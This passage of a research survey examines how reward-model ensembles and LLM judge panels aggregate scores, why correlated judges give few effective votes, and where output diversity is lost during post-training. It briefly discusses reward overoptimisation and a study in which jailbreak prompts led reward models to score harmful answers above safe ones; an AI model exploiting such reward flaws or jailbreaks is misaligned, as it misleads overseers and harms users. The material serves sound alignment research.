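In that experiment, avoiding contested answers was right. The five judges had learned from the same labels and differed only in their random seeds, so any disagreement between them had to be error. The flipped labels were also errors, introduced deliberately.

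Quan (2024) notes in *DMoERM* that human annotators typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons, partly because one answer is often better in one respect and worse in another. Annotators agreed more often when Quan asked them about single qualities, such as readability or logic, than when they compared whole answers. A penalty on variance treats a difference in priorities between two judges the same way as a mistake.

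In the Mother's Day example, flowers led the handwritten letter by only 0.3 points on the mean score, but they lead by 7 to 4 on the lowest score. GRPO advantages computed from the lowest scores are +1.4 for flowers, zero for both the letter and the pottery lesson, and −1.4 for the Father's Day answer. Training on the lowest score therefore doesn't reinforce the letter, whereas training on the mean reinforced it almost as strongly as the flowers.

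It is also unclear how much the penalties add. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models on summaries and chat. They found that the rules for combining scores usually differed little in performance. Taking the mean was best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by the mean score of five separately pretrained judges beat the original model's output 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the average single judge. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still favors the lowest score, partly because it is simple to implement.

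Part of the conflict with Coste and colleagues may come from differences in method. Eisenstein and colleagues chose from at most 64 answers and flipped no labels, whereas Coste and colleagues chose from as many as 12,500 and flipped some. For pools of ordinary size, the plain mean of the judges' scores seems to give most of the benefit without marking down answers merely because judges disagree about them.

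Taking the lowest score also works only if the judges' scores are comparable. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which fix the differences between scores but not their zero point, so one judge's 2 may mean the same as another's 5. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a training term that pulled scores towards zero before the lowest score or the median was meaningful.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a weak guide to its errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.36. They distinguish uncertainty that more data could reduce from real variation in human labels, which would remain. In their data, this variation was often large enough to obscure the reducible uncertainty.

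A penalty for disagreement also cannot correct an error that every judge makes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of a chat model's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. The judges all scored lists highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise, and the panel itself made the answers more alike.

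Sometimes developers want to avoid an answer even though raters have real reasons to disagree about it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a reward model on a mixture of judgments about helpfulness and judgments about harm, and had it predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. When they used the average of the range, the reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 32.1% of the time. Using the bottom 1% of the range reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Harmful answers to jailbreaks score well on one standard and badly on the other, so they rank lower when judged by the bottom of their range. The same method would presumably also mark down a frank answer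 about drug use that some raters found useful and others found dangerous.

### Caution without a panel

A single judge can be pessimistic too. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) modify best-of-n by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity from each answer's score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then use the network's error on each answer as the penalty. The error is larger on atypical answers.

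On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, standard best-of-512 was right 71.5% of the time and the penalised version 81.1%. But choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3%, so a preference for typical answers could account for nearly all of the gain. This works in mathematics because a competent model's typical answer tends to be right. Applied to a request for a story, the same rule would build in typicality bias.

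Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier pessimistic method for blocking unusual answers that were in fact better. They scored only whether final answers were correct, so their experiments can't show whether the new method avoids this problem on open-ended tasks.

### The panel inside a single reward model

A developer who uses only one reward model hasn't escaped the problem of aggregation. Reward models usually learn from comparisons by many people, and pooling those people's labels combines their preferences by a rule that nobody explicitly chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the rule is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's contemporary and rival in voting theory. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to another answer drawn at random from the pool:

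$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\bigl[P(y \succ y')\bigr]$$

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that standard training ranks answers by their average win rates. The training assumes that $y$ beats $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average win rate in the data. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

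When several judges choose, the strength of each judge's preference counts for little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students. Suppose this information lowers satisfaction by one point for each of the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 20 points for each of the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but answers that include it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave it out.

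A rule that averaged people's scores would include the grant information, though Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving weight to the most extreme preferences can be dangerous too. They also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average.

An answer's Borda rank also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Among A, B and C from the first table, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%, so A comes first. If a fourth answer, D, joins the pool as a slightly worse version of the compromise, C, and all five judges give it a 6, A still wins 60% of its comparisons. But C now wins 67%, because every judge prefers it to D, and moves into first place although no judge has changed any score.

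Halpern and colleagues say this favours broad acceptability over deep support, and they cite the classic criticism that the Borda count gives bland candidates an advantage over distinctive ones. They also note that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer. If a model generates mostly variations on its conventional answer, the best variation gains an advantage from the others, as C does from D.

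The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model must score all answers with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

Many developers also replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the rule from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of the others they beat in a majority vote. With D in the pool, A beats all three other answers and C beats only two. The same five judges therefore produce a reward model that ranks C, the compromise, first if the developer pools their labels, and A, the majority's favourite, first if each pair is decided by majority vote. B, which two of the five judges like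 best, ranks third or lower either way.

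## Does agreement among model judges mean much?

Agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. Nine or ten model judges often provide only about as much information as two to four independent judges. On matters of taste, models can agree with each other as closely as people agree with each other, but agree much less with people.

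### The effective number of votes

Suppose $k$ judges score the same answers, and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of $\rho$. At $\rho=0$, one judge's mistake is no clue to whether another made it, and at $\rho=1$ all the judges make identical mistakes. Correlation multiplies the variance of the judges' average error by $1+(k-1)\rho$. Dividing the number of judges by that factor gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent judges would carry as much information:

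$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with $\rho=0.21$ are equivalent to $10/2.89$, or about 3.5, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent votes cannot exceed $1/\rho$. At this correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five.

### Panels on questions with an answer key

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about short texts, such as whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A hundred people answered each question, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's. The nine judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5 effective votes, and 2.0 on another test where they chose the better of two answers. The same calculation for human annotators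 gave 4.0 to 5.8.

On the first dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer needs an answer key to know which judge is best, and the average judge on the first dataset was right only about 67.5% of the time, so using the panel did protect against picking a weak one. It couldn't catch mistakes that the judges shared, however. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges of the same ability would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time.

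The figure of 3.5 votes for ten judges comes from Hossain and colleagues, who gave five small open-weight models two different prompts each and had them pick the better answer in 1,133 pairs. They also tested some of the most capable commercial models on a subset of 400 pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
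| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The most accurate panel has the fewest effective votes. For removing wrong answers, the quality of the judges matters more than their independence, and Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Errors were about as correlated between commercial judges from different companies (0.42 on average) as among the three Gemini models (0.40). Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since judges that are right 92% of the time will appear to err together wherever the key is wrong.

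Counting correlated votes as independent can also mislead a developer who is comparing two systems. If ten judges each compare the systems' answers to 100 prompts, the developer appears to have 1,000 pieces of evidence. In one category of prompts, a test that counted every vote as independent showed a significant difference in 79% of resampled comparisons, while a test that counted each prompt once showed one in 52%. On mathematics prompts, the two tests almost always gave the same result.

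### Compared with people who disagree

*Nine Judges* treats the majority's answer as correct even when many of the hundred people chose another, so a judge that shares the minority's reading counts as wrong. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, avoid this by comparing the split among 32 models' answers with the split among the hundred people's. They then ask how many people, drawn at random, would match the hundred people's split as well as the models do.

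The model judges were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. Adding unlimited judges of the same kind would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, 32 models were worth 1.5 people. Asking five people would show how opinion divides on questions like these better than asking 32 models.

The 32 models differed from one another, but their differences didn't match those among people. By a measure of how many distinct ways they departed from the human split, they were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people on the three datasets. Choosing the panel more carefully helps somewhat. When Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with individually weaker ones, the diversity measure rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and tested the panels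 on the same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

These tasks still ask for one of a few labels. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied scores for open-ended answers in eight Indian languages, on everyday subjects such as health and personal finance. Five models and three people scored each answer. The table gives the average correlation between two models' scores, between two people's scores, and between a model's scores and a person's.

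| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. This gap was much smaller on the checkable criterion. A developer who saw only the first column couldn't tell these cases apart. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly reports that judges agreed more with each other than with the reference labels on all seven graded scoring tasks.

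Averaging more judges brings the scores closer to people's, up to a limit. For acceptable language, a single judge's correlation with the average of two people is about 0.25, and the projected correlation for an unlimited panel is about 0.40. A third person's correlation with that average is 0.43. On the checkable criterion, averaging two judges was enough to exceed the third person's correlation.

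Model judges and human raters have to be compared on equal terms, because it is easier to agree with the average of several people's scores than with one person's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examines three software engineering benchmarks by comparing both with the same group of people. On all three, the best model judges agreed with the group less than a human rater did.

Model judges can agree closely with each other even when they predict poorly. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked models to predict which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real trial with visitors. Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. Two different Gemini models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, and one model with two different prompts agreed at 0.88, but each agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. When two panels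 were both unanimous, they always picked the same version (34 cases for the two models and 36 for the two prompts).

Part of the gap comes from the outcomes, since 44% of the recorded winners came from trials without a statistically significant difference. But the judges agreed more with those doubtful results than with the reliable ones. Dooskin's explanation is that the models and the people who compiled the results had the same ideas about what makes a good web page. Shared beliefs can produce a false consensus in people too. Fifteen human specialists who judged 50 of the trials did no better than the models. Their agreement with each other was 0.53, which made them equivalent to 1.8 independent experts, and their agreement with the outcomes was −0.03.

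### What correlation does to a consensus filter

A unanimity rule rejects fewer answers when the judges' verdicts are correlated. In the earlier calculation, unusual answers made up 11% of those that passed nine independent judges, compared with 44% of those that passed a single judge. Suppose instead that the nine judges share a single verdict on 39% of answers and decide independently on the rest. Any two of them then have a correlation of 0.39, the figure from the first dataset in *Nine Judges*. Unusual answers now pass 34% of the time instead of 8%, and make up 31% of the answers that pass.

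The judges' shared taste, however, survives averaging. If each judge's departures from human preferences consist of a part common to all the judges and a part peculiar to that judge, the common part's share of the variation in the panel's average is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.39$, that share is 39% for one judge and 85% for nine. When Li and colleagues measured the effect directly, averaging 32 models removed only 56% to 66% of the variance in a typical judge's departures from the human split, whereas averaging 32 independent judges would remove 97%.

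When every judge must approve an answer, a panel of models therefore rejects fewer unusual answers than independent judges would. But the panel's choices follow the models' shared preference more closely than any single model's choices do. The winning answer may be the models' favourite without being most people's favourite or a compromise among people.

### What do the judges have in common?

Some shared preferences concern format and length. In an early example, from experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), lists spread through chat answers even though the reward models had learned language separately, from different random starting points, and lists were equally common in the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. On another task, training with a panel doubled the length of summaries, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those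 they rejected. A panel trained to check facts instead made the summaries shorter and reduced how many numbers they contained.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that judges that disagree about borderline answers can still extrapolate in the same way to answers unlike any in their training data. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards those answers. Panels whose members were trained separately from the start did somewhat better than panels whose members differed only in their final training, but their members still shared errors of this kind.

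Fiction is a harder test, because there is no answer key and familiar writing isn't necessarily better. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and a model judge rated them on eleven qualities, on a five-point scale, without knowing who had written them. Three of the eleven show the pattern:

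| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Model: human stories | Model: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the AI stories significantly higher than the human stories on authenticity and elaboration, with no clear difference on the other nine qualities. The model judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven. Its surprise ratings for the human stories had almost no correlation with the readers' (0.01). It also tended to give lower ratings to text that was harder for it to predict, even for novelty and surprise. Readers also did this slightly, so the judge's ratings may exaggerate a human preference.

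This is weaker evidence about consensus filters than it first appears. The experiment used only one model judge, so it can't show whether other judges share its taste. A filter also normally chooses among only AI-written answers, so it matters whether judges prefer the more predictable of two AI-written stories. This judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so those scores don't show which ones it preferred.

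In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested that with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used every version from each family's training both to write stories and to judge pairs of stories written by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable. As measured by a model from the other family, each word or word piece became 7% to 9% less surprising in OLMo-2's stories and 24% to 25% less surprising in Zephyr's.

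This training hardly changed the judges' preferences. When asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge showed an estimated increase of even one percentage point in its preference for the more predictable one. OLMo-2's judges slightly favoured predictable stories at every stage, including before this training, and Zephyr's slightly favoured less predictable ones, but most of these differences were within the margin of error. Because the experiment used only ten writing prompts, it can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability.

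These small models show no sign of a growing shared taste for predictable fiction. Training did make the judges more sensitive to a story's length and to the order of the two stories. It also made "Which is more creative?" a useless question. One Zephyr judge preferred a story's words in scrambled order to the story itself 87% of the time. Larger models may behave differently, but a panel that agrees about creativity could be agreeing about something other than creativity.

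Judges also share a bias towards writing labelled as human. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that labelling a text as human-written instead of AI-written made people 13.7 percentage points more favourable to it, and models 34.3 points. The bias also appeared in a larger test where 14 models judged each other's writing. So models can prefer AI-written stories when they don't know the author, but rate the same kind of writing lower when they're told it is AI-written. A filter that hides authorship avoids the bias against AI labels but not the preference for AI-written stories.

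### Judges that confer before scoring

Some developers let judges discuss an answer before they settle on a score. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared this with a single judge on 600 Korean essays and 700 article summaries. In the discussion, two copies of the same model played a strict judge and a lenient one. They scored each text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four more rounds. The final score was the mean of the two.

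Averaged over six models, the single judge matched human scores better than the discussing pair did. Its typical error on the essays was 0.64 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.94 for the pair. For the summaries, the errors were 0.68 and 0.81. The strict judge dominated the discussion, so the final scores were too low. People gave the essays an average of 3.49, the single judge gave 3.35 and the pair gave 2.90. Assigning the roles to different models didn't solve the problem, and none of the mixed pairs beat the best single judge.

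Song and colleagues mainly blame the strict role for the low scores, because two neutral judges who conferred had errors of only 0.73 and 0.69. That explains the scores, but best-of-n depends on how a judge ranks answers, and the essay results suggest that the discussion itself harmed ranking more than the strict role did. A strict judge working alone ranked the essays almost exactly as well as the single neutral judge, and both had a correlation of 0.50 with human rankings. The correlation fell to 0.45 for two neutral judges who conferred and to 0.42 for the strict and lenient pair. On the summaries, a neutral discussion made little difference to the ranking.

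Discussion can also reduce the range of opinion in a group. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and opinions on a contested topic. The copies discussed it for ten rounds, and in a parallel run each copy reread only its own earlier replies. The variance in opinions fell by 44% on average even without discussion, but the discussing group ended up less varied in 98 of 108 comparisons.

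Opinions were evenly balanced at the start, but in 53 of the 108 runs, every member that still held a position ended on the same side. The groups didn't generally settle on a compromise. Prompts designed to preserve disagreement mostly delayed the convergence by about one round. These groups were debating an issue, not scoring answers, so they are only an indirect guide to panels of judges.

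## How much variety do trained models lose, and at which stage?

In the most detailed measurement so far, finished models kept about a third of the variety in meaning that they had after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Most of the loss came while the models were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training. That limits how much of the loss can be due to judges, though judges may also have helped choose the examples.

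Researchers first suspected preference training of reducing variety. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries less varied, but they saw no clear difference on general instructions. To find out which stage reduces variety most, researchers need copies of the same model from every stage, which few developers release.

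### One base model, three kinds of training

The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, released checkpoints from its training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from summaries and mathematics to fiction and contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

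All 13 checkpoints descend from one base model. In the reasoning line, the model first imitates about 2.3 million worked answers written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then goes through preference training with DPO, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The instruction line has the same three stages, but its examples come from more sources and leave out the reasoning. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

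| Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning for the instruction line started from the reasoning model that had already lost 62% of its variety, and the broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. So fine-tuning can add variety as well as remove it, although some of the recovery may come from retraining a narrowed model on any new data.

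Training made the models' answers less varied in meaning, with the average Vendi score falling from about 3.4 distinct answers to 1.8, while the variety of vocabulary held steady or rose. On story prompts in the reasoning line, semantic diversity dropped from 0.54 to 0.20 as the vocabulary measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the stories would have seemed more varied after training if judged by word choice alone.

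Reasoning before answering did not cause the loss of variety either. When Karouzos and colleagues made the finished reasoning model answer directly, its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 18 points, but its answers were just as alike. Summaries were an exception, which they do not discuss. Without the reasoning, summaries became about twice as varied but also much worse.

The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because much of this training changed the model too little to reduce its variety much. On GSM8K the RL-Zero models were right 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, and their stories were no better than the base model's. One variant trained for longer on code did learn to solve about two thirds of the problems in the programming test HumanEval. The overall spread of its answers stayed slightly above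 the base model's, but its correct answers varied less (0.071 compared with 0.123).

### How much of this can judges explain?

If judges caused all the variety lost in preference training, they would account for about a third of the instruction line's total loss of variety and about 6% of the reasoning line's.

Even that may be too much. The reasoning line's preference pairs came from delta learning, which takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, so no judge has to compare them. The instruction line added pairs that a GPT model had judged, and it lost more variety at this stage. But Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the starting point, since the reasoning model had little variety left to lose. The experiment can't separate the effect of the judged pairs from that of the starting point.

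However, a loss of variety that appears at one stage may have its cause elsewhere. The models that wrote the fine-tuning examples had themselves been trained, and developers commonly use judges to filter such examples. Karouzos and colleagues don't report whether anyone filtered these. If a developer fine-tunes only on answers that a panel approves, the panel's whole effect on variety will appear as a loss at supervised fine-tuning.

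A theorem makes this more precise. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure uniformity by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For longer texts they use the average similarity of two answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $p$ is the distribution that the examples come from and $q$ is the model's, they prove that

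$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

where $C$ is the collision probability. The divergence on the right is what supervised fine-tuning reduces. A model that fits its examples closely must therefore end up about as varied as they are, whether the examples came from a thousand people or from what was left after nine judges had finished with them.

Karouzos and colleagues think the reasoning line lost so much variety because two teachers are a narrow source. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in Olmo 3 and in another open family, Tülu 3, and that later stages made them only slightly more similar. But they explain this differently, arguing that fine-tuning mostly reveals preferences the model acquired in pretraining.

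To test this, they fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples, including 30 that showed how to write a metaphor but none about the test topics. The model still favoured particular metaphors, such as a river for time. They then added one metaphor for each test topic. When the added metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, but when it was the sixth most common, its share reached only 1% to 12%. Adding a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

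This shows that one example has a weak influence. Fine-tuning can still introduce new content, since five to seven copies of the same implausible metaphor for time were enough for the model to learn it.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) found evidence for both accounts. Parikh asked models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", and ran the same prompts on open checkpoints from each stage of training. The table shows the average entropy of each checkpoint's answers, expressed as an equivalent number of equally likely answers.

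| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 15.1 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Some of the first drop occurs because the model learns to answer the question, while a base model may continue the text in some other way. So Parikh also looked at the probabilities that the base models gave to about six leading answers in each category. In 56% to 68% of categories, the base models already gave the highest of these probabilities to the answer most popular among current models, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but it did increase the popular answer's probability in the largest model.

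On the prompt "Pick a word", by contrast, the training stages after supervised fine-tuning made the model slightly less predictable. The Olmo 3.1 base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning that word was the most common answer, at 14%. Preference training then cut its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

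Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how much of the lost variety came from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones. Any drop in the second measurement means the correct answers became less varied.

The share of the drop that remained among correct answers varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and 57% to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems. For code, it was 38% on the MBPP benchmark and less than 10% on HumanEval, where nearly all the lost variety had been among wrong answers. These shares may be somewhat low, since the distances that Karouzos and colleagues list for the two finished models imply 62% to 65% on MBPP and over 90% on IFEval.

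Sameness among right answers can still be a practical drawback, because voting and best-of-n both need answers that differ. On one set of algebra problems, two models were each right about 49% of the time on a single attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the model with more varied correct answers and by 7 for the other.

The same calculation isn't possible for stories, which have no answer key. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, both finished models beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but the number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Most of the rise in win rate and most of the loss of variety had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the instruction model won 93% of comparisons with 3.2 distinct stories and the reasoning model won 97% with 2.9.

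It is hard to say how much of that lost variety was worth having, given how poorly the base model's stories did. But the comparison also misses a drawback of losing variety, because a judge that sees one story from each model cannot penalise a model for writing nearly the same story every time.

Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found more favourable results for preference training. They counted only variety among answers that were good enough, and preference-tuned models scored higher on that measure. A model can score higher on such a measure simply by producing more good answers. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, of which four are usable and all different, while a tuned model writes 16 usable stories of six kinds. The tuned model produces more distinct usable stories, but two of its usable stories picked at random are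 more likely to be alike.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. Someone who samples many answers and throws away the bad ones is better off with the tuned model. But the tuned model may do worse when a thousand people each ask for one story and the stories need to differ from one another.

### Do different models give the same answers?

A developer whose model repeats itself could draw candidates from several models instead. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much that would help. They took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, reporting results for 25 of the models in detail. Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers' embeddings was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for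 a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues compared those numbers with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same question would exceed that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of all same-prompt pairs were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

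So there is still a real effect, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the best-known example, in which answers to "Write a metaphor about time" supposedly fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. They used a model to label the ideas in 2,150 of the original answers. By those labels, 90% used a river, only 3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many rarer ideas. This pattern differs from the one first reported but is hardly more varied. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without human answers for comparison, nobody can say whether the pattern is unusual.

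Embeddings also miss much of what readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and almost no correlation with the ratings of form. A method that matched the answers sentence by sentence had a correlation of 0.61 with the ratings of meaning. Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 recent models on 25 measures and found that their answers were close in overall meaning but differed in wording, layout, openings and closings. A pool of answers from several models will therefore look more varied than a pool from one, but much of the difference may be in presentation.

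Parikh's census checks whether one-word answers match, so it doesn't need embeddings. It covers 105 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, most of which gave eight answers to each prompt. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the same second choice. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

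### Do judges follow people when people disagree?

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the scores from six reward models and four model judges matched the average human rating. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5, and another 25 compare each of 500 pairs. The match was substantially worse for answers that people rated about equally good, and for answers that raters disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the judges' scores reflect a single standard of quality and differ between answers that people like equally.

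However, the comparison itself causes part of the drop. Answers with nearly the same average rating have few real differences for a judge to detect, and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation in their averages. When raters are divided, their average is also less certain. Even a judge whose scores matched public opinion exactly would have a lower correlation on these answers. A fairer test would measure how well a second group of people could predict the first group's averages on the same answers.

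The result also doesn't show that judges give contested answers lower ratings. Parikh cites it as evidence that judges prefer the most common answers, but a correlation with average ratings doesn't test that.

### Too uniform, or too varied?

Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people directly, by dividing the model's collision probability by the human one:

$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})}$$

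The model is too uniform if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1. If people split 70–30 between two views, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always gives the majority view then has a ratio of 1.72, and one that splits its answers evenly has a ratio of 0.86. A model that gave the minority view 70% of the time would have a ratio of 1, so the ratio can't show whose views a model has dropped.

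They tested four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with the two Gemma models too uniform and the two Qwen models too varied. The human programs had all passed their tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Some of the excess variety in the Qwen models may therefore come from mistakes, as it did for the Olmo base model on HumanEval.

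Fine-tuning on human answers moved the models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. After training on more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more than any other training stage in Olmo 3, but here it restored variety because the examples came from many different people.

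Much larger models are also more uniform than people when they have to name one thing. For 20 of the census categories, Parikh found older surveys in which people listed examples. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but 36% of people's first answers. For trees, for example, 31% of people said "oak" first. The models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Countries were the clearest exception. Two thirds of people named their own, the United States, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. The comparison is only approximate, because the people were American students in about 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could instead of choosing one. A broader group of people would probably have varied more.

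In *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Wright and colleagues (2026) counted the different claims that models make about a topic in factual writing. All 27 models they tested gave a narrower range of claims than a web search did.

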